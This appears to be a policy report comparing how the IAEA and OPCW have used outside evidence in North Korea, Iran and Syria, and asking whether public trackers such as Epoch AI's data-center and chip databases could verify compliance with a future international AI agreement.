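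Ten years earlier, the Agency had used a government's secret evidence to support a formal demand. North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in 1992, and inspectors' first checks indicated that the country had reprocessed more reactor fuel than it had declared. In February 1993, with American permission, the Secretariat showed American satellite photographs to the Board of Governors in a closed session. They appeared to show that North Korea had buried a reprocessing waste site at Yongbyon and planted trees over it.

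Three days later the Board called on North Korea to accept a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. According to Mayhew, the Agency had formally used special inspections only three times before 1992, always at places the state had declared. North Korea replied that these were military sites with no nuclear role, and that the Agency had no business using intelligence from a hostile country. In March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions.

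The pictures alone would have been a weak basis for that vote, because Board members could not check how the United States, North Korea's main adversary, had selected or processed them. But inspectors had also taken their own samples at Yongbyon, and the analysis of those samples did not depend on the pictures. Together, the two kinds of evidence persuaded most governments, but they did not establish what was in the buried building, because North Korea never accepted the special inspection.

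The 1993 session set a precedent for showing the Board images from a state's national technical means. Today the Agency could often order a commercial image of the same place and know where it came from. A Board member with doubts could buy a copy and have its own analysts examine it. The interpretation could still be wrong, but states could no longer object that only the accuser has seen the original.

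### Checking the method: the dispute over the State-level concept

From 2012 to 2014, governments argued over how the IAEA's own staff handle outside information. The State-level concept, under which the Agency plans safeguards for a country as a whole, was named in its annual report for 2004, but Mayhew found no serious challenge to it until the Board met in June 2012. Some governments then complained that they could not tell which states the Agency was applying it to, or how it differed from integrated safeguards. Russia accused the Secretariat of following the General Conference's resolutions selectively and of making decisions "behind closed doors".

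Mayhew interviewed former officials and diplomats to find out why the objections came so late. In June 2011 the Board had found Syria in non-compliance over the building at Al Kibar, relying largely on American intelligence. Some governments had not known that the Agency used such intelligence, or disliked it. The head of safeguards, Herman Nackaerts, had also given a speech in 2010 that made an existing practice sound new. The annual report for 2011 described the practice in more detail than before.

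The Agency inadvertently made matters worse by calling its approach "information-driven safeguards". Its advisers preferred this phrase to "risk-informed" because it sounded less subjective. They meant all information, including inspectors' measurements, but critics understood it to mean that foreign intelligence would drive the process. The Agency stopped using the phrase after 2011.

The Director General's first full report on the concept, in August 2013, provoked more anger. Governments feared that political judgements would enter safeguards conclusions, and that the Agency would use the concept as a "back door" to Additional Protocol powers in countries without a protocol. Some believed that the Secretariat had consulted other governments but not them. Senior officials also contradicted one another in front of the Board about whether the concept was the same as integrated safeguards.

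Much of the argument concerned "State-specific factors", the characteristics of a country that staff consider when planning its safeguards. Some governments thought that judging a country's own nuclear accounting system would disadvantage developing countries. Others objected that "cooperation" with the Agency was too vague to measure, and that assessing it could become a judgement about a state's intentions.

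Tero Varjoranta, who took charge of safeguards in October 2013, invited written questions and held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014. The document that followed in August, GOV/2014/41, answered many of the objections. The IAEA said that the concept created no new rights or obligations and would not change the kinds of information it used. It limited State-specific factors to six:

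- the type of safeguards agreement and the latest conclusion;
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities;
- the quality of its nuclear accounting system;
- whether the Agency can use particular measures there, such as remote monitoring;
- cooperation between the state and the Agency;
- the Agency's experience of working in the country.

The Agency also defined cooperation by facts it could record, such as whether reports arrive complete and on time, whether inspectors get visas and access, and how the state responds to questions. Mayhew considers this a fair answer, because staff can date a late report or a refused visa. A factor can matter even when nobody accuses the state of anything. For example, the Agency could not renew its broader conclusion for Libya for 2019 because it could not reach every location under safeguards during the civil war.

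Under this definition, outside information can still have an indirect influence. If a newspaper story leads the Agency to ask a question and the state answers slowly, the delay can count as poor cooperation even if the story was false. A state that suspects foreign governments of planting such stories will not see the factor as wholly objective.

Most governments, including some of the critics, received the 2014 document well. But two months later Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the IAEA Board, told an Agency symposium that member states were expected to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He warned that the Agency could become a "supranational structure" that collected and analysed intelligence.

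Mayhew calls these fears unfounded. He points to the Niger documents, a case in which the Secretariat exercised good judgement, but Berdennikov wanted governments to be able to check that judgement for themselves. Mayhew also argues that the Agency can act on an allegation only if it names a place that inspectors can visit. That argument does not apply in North Korea or at Iran's bombed sites, where the Agency has had to judge without visits.

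Russian and American specialists returned to the problem in 2019 and 2020, at meetings organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington foundation, and the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Moscow. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020) collects papers from the meetings. Berdennikov wrote one of them with Thomas Countryman, a former senior US diplomat, and two others. The four agreed that the Agency should base its conclusions on its own safeguards activities, including its analysis of information, and not on guesses about a state's intentions. They also wanted the Secretariat to describe to the Board the information behind its conclusions and to defend it in open discussion.

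| Objection in 2012–2014 | IAEA's answer in 2014 | What the experts still found unresolved in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretariat alone decides which outside information to believe | Staff validate all information before using it | Governments need an explanation of how staff corroborate it |
| State-specific factors let politics in | There are six factors, all based on facts | It is unclear how staff assess and apply them |
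| The concept is a back door to the Additional Protocol | Protocol measures apply only where a protocol is in force | The concept must not become a substitute for a protocol |
| The Secretariat decides in private | It will consult states and report to the Board | A state cannot see the approach written for it, and nobody outside has assessed the approaches |

The organisers noticed that disagreements did not always follow national lines. Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA often agreed with one another against people who had worked for national governments. This suggests that the dispute was partly about what the IAEA Secretariat shows member states, a problem that better reporting can reduce. But the participants spoke for themselves, not for their governments.

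Some of them also suggested a standard procedure for receiving outside information, and a "safeguards auditor". The Agency has since adopted one of their recommendations, performance targets for each step on a state's possible route to a bomb. Explaining its evidence more fully is harder, because a government that supplies secret information may refuse to let the Secretariat describe it to the Board's 35 members. Public evidence avoids this problem, and governments that object to secret tips have good reason to prefer it, because their own experts can examine a published paper or a commercial image.

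### Who chooses the targets

Even an accurate finding with an open method can be part of an unfair pattern. If monitors examine ten countries closely and ignore a hundred others, nearly all the violations they find will be in the ten. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, the report of a 2023 workshop at Princeton University, makes this criticism of today's outside analysts. Most of them work in the United States and Western Europe, where they have money, skills and access to the media. The report argues that this concentration directs attention to countries that already concern American leaders and their allies. It calls the pattern a "selective gaze", a phrase borrowed from two other scholars.

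The workshop report describes a self-sustaining pattern. A government's policy or a specific tip draws analysts to an adversary's programme. They buy satellite images, interpret them and give the results to the press. The coverage leads politicians to call for an investigation, which raises new questions for analysts to pursue. Throughout, the analysts tend to treat anything hidden as a threat.

Commercial satellite companies reinforce this concentration. They screen customers for skills and intended use, which favours experienced organisations, and governments are often their largest buyers. The United Nations trains developing countries to use satellite data for economic and social purposes, but its space office has no mandate to teach them to monitor weapons programmes.

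The best-known findings fit the criticism that outside monitors focus on adversaries of the United States. Kangson, Natanz, Al Kibar and Lavizan-3 were all in North Korea, Iran or Syria. This is partly because analysts were looking in the right places. Three of the four allegations led to undeclared or unreported facilities. But those successes don't show what analysts missed elsewhere. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. It did so after its Additional Protocol entered into force, not in response to an outside group's satellite images.

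Defenders of outside analysis reply that public methods let anyone refute a claim. Ashdown notes that published analysis can invite comment and "challenge orthodoxies", which secret intelligence seldom can. American groups have published findings that favoured their own government's adversaries. The Middlebury team discredited the photograph that an exile group used against Iran in 2015, and seismologists at Columbia University contradicted US officials who suspected Russia of a nuclear test in 1997. A state that dislikes a finding can hire its own analysts and publish a rebuttal.

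Rebuttal is much better at correcting false accusations than at exposing missed violations, because when nobody watches a country there is no report to refute. Rebuttal also costs money, and countries that lack analysts to make claims lack them to answer claims too. A poor state accused over a satellite image may have no specialist who can explain why a ventilated hall is only a factory.

More monitors in more countries would address the bias more directly. The Princeton paper cites Brazil, which gives away images from its civilian satellites and has signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and suggests a regional conference on what Brazil's neighbours could do. Existing groups can also choose which sites to watch by a consistent rule. When Open Nuclear Network and VERTIC watched nuclear test sites in 2023 and 2024, they included Nevada along with the Russian, Chinese and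 North Korean sites, which made it harder to accuse them of watching only one side.

The workshop report also raises a deeper objection, that transparency can look like a demand by powerful countries on weaker ones and that publishing nuclear information may encourage arms racing. This objection is weaker for civilian nuclear material, because states with comprehensive safeguards agreements have already accepted verification of all of it, than for details of military bases and forces that no treaty requires a state to reveal.

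### Who answers for a mistaken finding

Ashdown contrasts the accountability of outside analysts with that of government intelligence services. The services work in secret, but in democracies they answer to elected representatives and can discipline staff, though he acknowledges that this oversight has sometimes failed. Outside analysts work mostly in the open, but nobody has clear authority over them. A state that is wrongly accused may have no one to complain to except the analyst who accused it.

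IAEA staff answer to the Director General, and the Agency's Statute forbids them to take instructions from outside the Agency. TRAFFIC, which runs the ivory database, answers to the parties that appointed it. A self-appointed analyst who gets something wrong mainly risks a damaged reputation. That matters to someone whose living depends on being believed, but a dramatic claim may bring attention and donations before critics can correct it.

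Ashdown also treats the quality of analysis as an ethical matter. Good analysts assess each piece of evidence separately before combining them. Others fit everything into one compelling story, which can hide how weak each piece is. A photograph of a guarded building, a rumour about its owner and a delivery of steel may each have an innocent explanation, but together they can look convincing even though nobody has ruled those explanations out.

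Open-source analysis can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A worker who posts a photograph taken at a plant may not know that it contains anything useful to an analyst. If the analyst publishes it, the worker's employer or government may identify and punish him. Some researchers also create false accounts to get into private groups online. Ashdown notes that analysts outside government cannot appeal to national security to justify intrusive methods. If a treaty body relied on such evidence, the accused state could reasonably object to how the analyst had obtained it.

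As one remedy, Ashdown describes the "research warrants" that the cybersecurity researchers Ronald Deibert and Masashi Crete-Nishihata write and include in their published reports. These set out what the researchers are investigating and why, and have no legal force. If a nuclear analyst did the same, readers could see whether the analyst found a site through a systematic search, a press report or a government tip. This would also help with the suspicion that analysts choose their targets with bias.

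Open Nuclear Network has proposed a code of ethics for open-source analysis and has worked on ethical problems with the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American foundation. Critics can cite a code when an analyst breaks it, but it binds only those who accept it. Ashdown reports that practitioners in the Stanley Center's discussions saw considerable difficulties in creating a central authority for the field. Such an authority would have to judge matters of opinion and could not compel anyone who declined to join.

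The Princeton workshop debated whether open-source analysts should become a regulated profession. Regulation might attract state funding, which the field needs. Opponents feared it would narrow the field and lose discoveries made by people with unusual methods and motives. State funding would also strengthen the objection about targets, unless the money came from governments on different sides.

According to the workshop report, human rights investigators have made faster progress than nuclear analysts. They have guidelines for handling online material, and international criminal law defines the offences that their evidence can help to prove. They also soon learn to preserve videos properly because a judge can exclude badly preserved ones, whereas nuclear analysts have no comparable court.

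### The right to reply: chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's verification body, then sent a fact-finding mission to examine reports of further attacks. The mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not by whom. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible.

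On 4 April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators judged a visit too dangerous, so they interviewed witnesses elsewhere, studied satellite images, and had specialists examine videos and photographs of the victims and of a crater in the road. Outside groups such as Bellingcat, a network of online investigators, published their own analyses of similar material.

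The investigators also had chemical evidence that did not depend on the videos. The sarin contained impurities that matched a precursor from Syria's stockpile, which the OPCW had sampled after Syria gave it up. In October 2017 the team concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

Syria and Russia rejected the investigators' conclusion. They objected that the investigators had not gone to the town and had taken no samples when they visited the airbase from which the aircraft had allegedly flown. They also objected to evidence from the White Helmets, rescue workers in rebel areas who received money from Western governments. Russia argued that the attack could have been staged, and cited hospital records that showed dozens of patients admitted before the attack. The investigators had reported this discrepancy themselves, but had not established whether it came from staging or poor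 record-keeping.

Some of these objections had substance. An investigator who cannot visit a site depends on people who can, and the people in Khan Shaykhun opposed the government. But samples that the Syrian government itself supplied from the town also contained sarin, so distrust of rebel sources could not account for the finding. Russia had also vetoed an extension of the team's mandate two days before the team delivered its conclusion, which suggests that Russia had concerns beyond the report's quality. Further vetoes in November ended the team's work.

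In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Russia and Syria said that this exceeded the treaty and infringed on the Security Council's authority. Syria refused to deal with the team created to do this work or admit it to the country. An accused state can therefore dispute the right to investigate as well as the evidence, and better evidence will not settle a dispute over the right to investigate.

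The most damaging dispute concerned Douma, near Damascus, where 43 people died on 7 April 2018. Inspectors reached the site two weeks later, and in 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. An OPCW engineer's dissenting assessment then leaked. He thought the two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia arranged for him to address members of the Security Council. The OPCW replied that he had not had access to all the evidence. But it had not published the disagreement, and the leak made the organisation appear to have suppressed it.

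The new OPCW team re-examined Douma and reported in January 2023. It investigated the explanations that Syria and Russia offered, including that the attack was staged, and said it found no concrete information to support them. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The team did not claim certainty, since "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for conviction.

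Giving Syria a chance to reply did not produce agreement, but it let other governments compare the two accounts, because the team could report which alternatives it had tested and which questions Syria had refused to answer. In April 2021, after earlier findings about other attacks, the parties suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstaining. Abstentions made up a quarter of the total, compared with about one in eight in the Board's 1993 vote on North Korea. Alliances and trade also affect such votes, so the comparison is only a rough measure of legitimacy.

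Bashar al-Assad's government rejected the earlier evidence. After that government fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities promised to cooperate and admitted OPCW teams, although the evidence had not changed.

### What procedure can supply

A treaty body can meet some of the five conditions through its own rules, even if the analyst who produced the finding ignored those conditions. The others depend on what the analyst did before the body saw the finding.

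| Condition | What the treaty body can do | What the analyst has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Obtain independent evidence of its own | Check the claim and state its uncertainty |
| Open method | Explain to the parties how staff assess evidence | Publish the images, dates and reasoning, and identify anything that comes from unnamed sources |
| Impartial targets | Put the same questions to every party in the same position | Explain the choice of site and say who paid for the work |
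| Accountability | Answer to the parties for any decision to use the finding | Correct mistakes publicly and accept a code of conduct |
| Reply | Question the state, set a deadline and record its answer | Ask for comment before publishing, where this is safe |

The treaty body has the most control over how a state replies, because it decides when to move from private questions to a public accusation and can wait until the state has had time to answer. If an outside analyst has already published the allegation, the state may prefer a public denial to a quiet correction. The treaty body therefore has reason to ask its own questions in private even when the allegation is public.

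Analysts have the most control over their method. A treaty body cannot check secret reasoning or make a self-appointed group hand over its sources, but it can decide which reports to treat as evidence and which only as leads. It could announce, for example, that it will cite an outside report as evidence only if the author has published the underlying material and disclosed any government source. Authors who want their work to count would then have a reason to comply, much as investigators adapt to the rules of a court.

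Corroboration can make up for an author's bias or lack of accountability if the verification body bases its final conclusion on its own work, as the Russian and American experts recommended. If inspectors find undeclared uranium in a workshop, it no longer matters much who first pointed to the workshop or why.

Corroborating outside monitors' allegations does not correct bias in which states they choose to examine. A treaty body that checks every allegation carefully but receives allegations about only three countries will find violations only in those three. To avoid this, its staff would have to search for the same signs in states that no outside group has accused, and pay for the extra images and analysts' time.

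## What public trackers could show about compliance with an AI agreement

Most outside nuclear analysts are Western and look mainly at countries that worry the US government. Groups that track AI have so far looked mostly at the United States, which has more large AI data centers than any other country. Many local governments there also post building permits online.

A data center houses and cools computers, and the largest ones for AI hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To train an AI model, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through these chips, which gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Running the finished model for users, called inference, needs the same kinds of chips.

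An agreement to limit AI would probably start with this hardware, because outsiders can see and count at least some of it. No such agreement exists yet, but one might contain the five obligations in the table.

| Obligation | Public trace of a breach | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centers | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines, permits | Small, buried or disguised sites; who uses the chips |
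| Declare chip stocks | Sales figures, trade records, smuggling prosecutions | Where most chips are; sales through middlemen |
| Stay under a training-compute limit | A published model whose details imply a larger run | Unreleased models; runs split between sites |
| Pause training | Signs that a site meant to be idle is running | Whether busy chips are training a model or serving users |
| Test models before release | A release without a test report | The quality of the tests; use inside the company |

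### What the trackers cover

Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, says it runs the largest set of public databases on AI. One of them records the training compute and other details of more than 3,200 AI systems. Others contain estimates of how many chips manufacturers sell and who owns and uses them.

Epoch AI's database of data centers has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* listed 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, accounted for 1.2 gigawatts.

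Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Sites missing from the database could therefore hold between 22% and 70% of the total.

The researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and satellite images. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: backup generators, an electrical substation, and rows of cooling units with fans. The chips turn their electricity into heat, so the type, number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the computers draw. The researchers then use the power to estimate the number of chips. If the company has not disclosed the type of chip, they infer it from which chips the owner was buying at the time.

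Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Their estimate for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is better supported, because six sources put each building's total power at between 139 and 190 megawatts.

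Epoch acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant share of AI computing capacity. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. In many places, permits are not available online. Even at a site they understand well, researchers may not know which company is using the chips, because rental contracts are often secret.

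The databases also depend on one another. Epoch calculates its coverage by comparing the data centers it has found with its own estimate of total chip sales, so if that estimate is too low, the coverage figure is too high. Epoch also uses its ownership estimates to infer which chips a site contains. Agreement between its data-center and ownership figures is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

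Other trackers are narrower or less open. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compiles figures on notable models, computing capacity and the location of data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model of data centers to companies. It also notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes it harder for an accused state's own analysts to repeat the work.

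### An undeclared 200-megawatt site

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every data center above 100 megawatts and bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A tracker then finds a 200-megawatt site that is missing from a state's declaration. Whether the site could break the training limit depends on four further assumptions:

- all 200 megawatts reach the computing equipment;
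- each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network;
- each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second;
- a training run achieves 35% of that maximum.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 200,000 kilowatts would power about 140,000 chips. Together they would perform 140,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁹, operations a second. They would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two million seconds, or 24 days.

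The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip is reasonable for recent chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last two rows use Epoch's estimates, given in simple 8-bit operations, for two real sites.

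| Assumption changed | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Cooling and other overheads take part of the 200 megawatts, leaving power for about 100,000 chips | 33 |
| Half of the chips serve users | 47 |
| Computing per megawatt as at Huawei's Horinger site in China | 18 |
| Computing per megawatt as at Colossus 2 | 7 |

In every case the site could exceed the limit in less than two months. But this shows only the site's capacity, because the same chips could spend the whole period answering users' questions. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about equally between inference and research, including training. In 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments, not to the final training of its models.

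The site might contain no AI chips. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is close in size to the imaginary site, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its power for computing at 170 megawatts. Workers cleared three zones there in October 2023, but the northern one never got the cooling that AI equipment needs. An analyst who counted every building at such a site would overestimate its capacity to train AI.

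A public tracker has time to find a site while it is being built, but may miss a run there. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first clearing of land and the opening of the first building, long enough for somebody to notice. To judge when a building was operating, analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and the coloured traces that spinning fans leave in satellite images. Their dated observations of 5 March and 12 May 2026 are 68 days apart, so a 24-day run could have begun and ended between them.

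A tracker may not even know whether the site is declared. If states' declarations are confidential, as they are at the IAEA, only the treaty body can compare them with what outsiders publish. A state might have declared the site under a different name or owner. Similarly, readers of Egypt's published uranium experiments could not tell which ones Egypt had reported.

### Small sites and missing chips

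A government planning a forbidden run would have good reason to avoid building a conspicuous 200-megawatt site. It could instead use distributed training, in which several data centers work on one model and exchange their results over a network. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites with 5,000 H100 chips each. Each site would need only about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Under the assumptions above, the 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, or 43 days if splitting the work across sites made the run 30% longer.

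Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each of these sites. About 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data center computing is unrelated to AI, so an extra 6-megawatt installation would not stand out. They conclude that a treaty body should concentrate on tracking the chips. Fewer than 20 factories can make them, and an inventory that began at the factories would cover the chips wherever they went.

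Public estimates of chip stocks are too imprecise to serve as that inventory. Companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. The uncertainty is greater where buyers are hiding something. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing capacity as one H100 chip provides.)

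Indictments and investigative reporting accounted for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents, equal to about a quarter of the roughly 1.2 million that China had bought legally or produced itself. If China had declared a total between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million, the estimate could not have shown the declaration to be false. But a declaration of 1.2 million would have conflicted with court records and press investigations, and a treaty body could have asked about individual shipments.

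An estimate of how many AI chips a country has does not show where they are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its chips unless sellers have to identify their customers. A treaty body would need resale records for the same reason, but companies normally keep these private.

### Training limits and pauses

Outsiders can check a training-compute limit most easily when the developer publishes the number and type of chips it used and the length of the run. They can then estimate the compute as in the 200-megawatt example. Many developers publish less. Google has not said how many of its 4,096-chip "superpods" it used to train one of its Gemini models, and outside estimates cited by Scher and Thiergart range from 12 to 19, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips.

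In May 2026 Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform, a large public library of AI models. It searched their descriptions, code pages and attached papers for the hardware used in training, and found little disclosure. These developers were among the least secretive in the industry, since they had released their models for anyone to download, whereas a developer that broke a limit could release nothing.

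It could also divide a large run into smaller ones or spread it among several cloud companies, a practice known as compute structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist look for ways to recognise this from what cloud companies can observe of their customers' chip use. The public has no access to that information, so a treaty body would have to obtain it from the companies or their governments.

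A fixed limit also becomes less useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. A tracker could correctly show that every known model was below the limit while new models became more capable every year.

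A pause in training would be even harder to monitor from public information if companies could keep serving users. Data centers give off heat whether they are training models or serving users, so steam over a cooling tower would not show which they were doing. Reduced power use would also be ambiguous, because data centers typically average only 60–80% of their capacity in normal operation. But if the agreement required whole sites to shut down, a running fan would be evidence of a breach.

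Inspectors would need access to the buildings to tell training from inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could limit how much data flows between groups of chips, since large training runs need much more of this traffic than serving text to users does. They also suggest recording power use and comparing it with that of known tasks, although they expect a determined state to make this difficult.

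The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California group where Scher and Thiergart wrote their survey, is more optimistic about catching a secret run. It has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that if governments registered nearly all existing chips at the start, few would be left for a secret project. Because the proposal also restricts the memory of unregistered machines, a cheating state would have to spread the work over tens of thousands of small installations and send technicians to all of them, and one of those technicians might report it.

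This addresses Scher and Thiergart's scenario of 20 hidden sites only if the initial registration succeeds. A state that kept 100,000 chips out of the register would not have to split them into such small groups unless it feared that someone would find larger ones. Public estimates of chip sales could show roughly how many chips a government should have registered.

### Testing before release

Of the five obligations, testing leaves the clearest public record, because a developer cannot sell a model in secret. Developers already publish "system cards", documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. If an agreement required one before every release, a missing card would be obvious the same day. Outsiders can also run their own tests on the released model and publish the results, as seismologists publish their own analyses of open recordings.

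Both checks come late if a model is dangerous as soon as it is released. They also reveal nothing about a model that the developer uses only inside the company, perhaps to write software or do research. Whether an agreement covered such a model would depend on how the agreement defined release.

A system card may also describe a different version from the one users receive, or tests that were too easy to reveal a danger. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure areas inside chips that could show both sides that the released model is the one that was tested, without exposing its weights. They doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a powerful state. They also consider the science of testing AI immature, so an authentic result might still miss the property governments cared about.

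### A public database and other proposals

Krawec lists 24 tools the IAEA already uses, grouped under the Agency's three categories of information, and looks for an equivalent of each in AI development and in computing hardware. She then rates how feasible each equivalent would be, based on technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between countries, the willingness of governments or companies, and the time required.

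Krawec rates a public version of the IAEA's Open Source Information System as highly feasible. It would collect model announcements, research papers, company disclosures, patents, social media posts and hardware shipping information, and label each item by country, company, model and chip. Independent researchers with enough money could build it without permission from any state or developer. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. Compulsory inventories of the hardware in each data center rate low because an international body would first need the power to demand them.

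The high rating refers to how easy the database would be to build, and Krawec acknowledges that its coverage would be "unavoidably incomplete". The database would also lack the kind of confidential reports and inspectors' measurements that the IAEA has, so its users could compare public items only with one another. It would still help a future treaty body by preserving years of announcements and permits that companies might later remove.

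An earlier inventory, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, covers ten methods and does not claim to be comprehensive. Three require access to sites or companies and two require special hardware. A government could use the other five without the suspected state's consent:

- observation from satellites and aircraft;
- reports from whistleblowers;
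- monitoring of energy use;
- analysis of customs records;
- tracking of payments.

The paper calls all five "national technical means", a broader use of the term than is usual in arms control. Outside groups can already do some of this work with commercial images and published trade figures. As a precedent, the paper cites Open Nuclear Network's images of China's test site. Bank records and detailed readings from power grids would normally be available only to governments.

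Wasil and colleagues also describe ways to evade each method. A state could put a data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment would not look out of place. It could buy chips through shell companies. Wasil and colleagues expect several imperfect methods together to catch what one would miss, but this holds only if no single deception can defeat them all. Hiding a data center in a power station might defeat both the satellite images and the energy readings, but not the customs records.

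Scher and Thiergart assign public information a smaller role because they assume the cheater is a well-resourced state. Their plan relies on counting chips, inspecting sites, interviewing staff and eventually adding monitoring devices to the chips. They would also monitor data center construction, and a public tracker could help inspectors decide where to look.

The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues (2025), examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Public evidence is much weaker under such assumptions, because a hostile state can keep permits offline, disguise buildings and punish people who post photographs. It would be more useful where governments mostly comply and want easy, inexpensive reassurance about ordinary sites.

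### How AI differs from nuclear material

Chips could take the place of uranium in a system of declarations and inspections like the one Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes. They are physical objects made in a few places, and inspectors could count them and seal them in a building. But civilian demand for chips is enormous and most of their uses are harmless, so a treaty body would have to track far more items through ordinary trade than it would for uranium.

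Private companies own most of the hardware, and the company that trains a model often does not own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. A developer in one country could train a model on chips owned by a company in a second country and housed in a third. An agreement would have to settle which of the three governments declares the training run. Trackers would have trouble filling a gap in the declarations, because it is usually easier to establish who owns chips than who is using them.

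The same hardware can serve permitted and forbidden purposes without modification. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons, but weapons material is more highly enriched, and inspectors can measure the difference. A forbidden training run leaves the chips physically unchanged, and the operator can delete the records. That would leave nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors found at Al Kibar after Syria had cleared the site.

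A training run produces a file of model weights. Copying that file to another country takes much less time than training the model and leaves the original in place. If inspectors later found the site and shut it down, the model could go on running elsewhere. A nuclear treaty body can hope to account for every kilogram of plutonium, but nobody can show by counting that a file has no other copies.

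AI development also has no counterpart to the seismic waves that stations abroad record from a nuclear test. The heat from a data center can be visible from space, but it shows only that equipment is running. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls the monitoring of computing resources "moderately transparent" and compares it with the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists then could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the treaty left out underground tests. They have since become much better at it, with decades of recorded explosions to learn from, but AI monitors have no comparable collection of secret training runs.

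An AI agreement might also leave less time to respond than a nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors schedule their visits partly by how long a state would need to turn its material into a bomb. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, suggests that the equivalent time for some dangerous changes in AI might be hours, minutes or even seconds, although he adds that the most dangerous activities may take months. Satellite images taken weeks apart could still reveal a new building in time, but not a change that a developer makes to an existing model in an afternoon.

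## Whether a treaty body could act on an AI tracker's findings

Suppose a tracker correctly identifies the undeclared 200-megawatt data center from the earlier example. A treaty body would still have to decide whether it may use the finding, and the accused state would look for reasons to exclude it. The state would probably look first at the tracker itself. Epoch AI, for example, already has a record that a hostile government could search.

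### Epoch AI's record

The case for acting on an outside finding depends on accuracy, an open method, impartial choice of targets, accountability and a chance for the state to reply. Epoch does best on the first two. Its power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If states had to declare every site above 100 megawatts, a site estimated at 200 megawatts would probably be over the threshold, since its true power would usually be at least 143. A site estimated at 130 megawatts could have a true power of only 93, in which case the state would have nothing to declare. A treaty body might therefore set aside tracker estimates below 140 megawatts unless it had other evidence.

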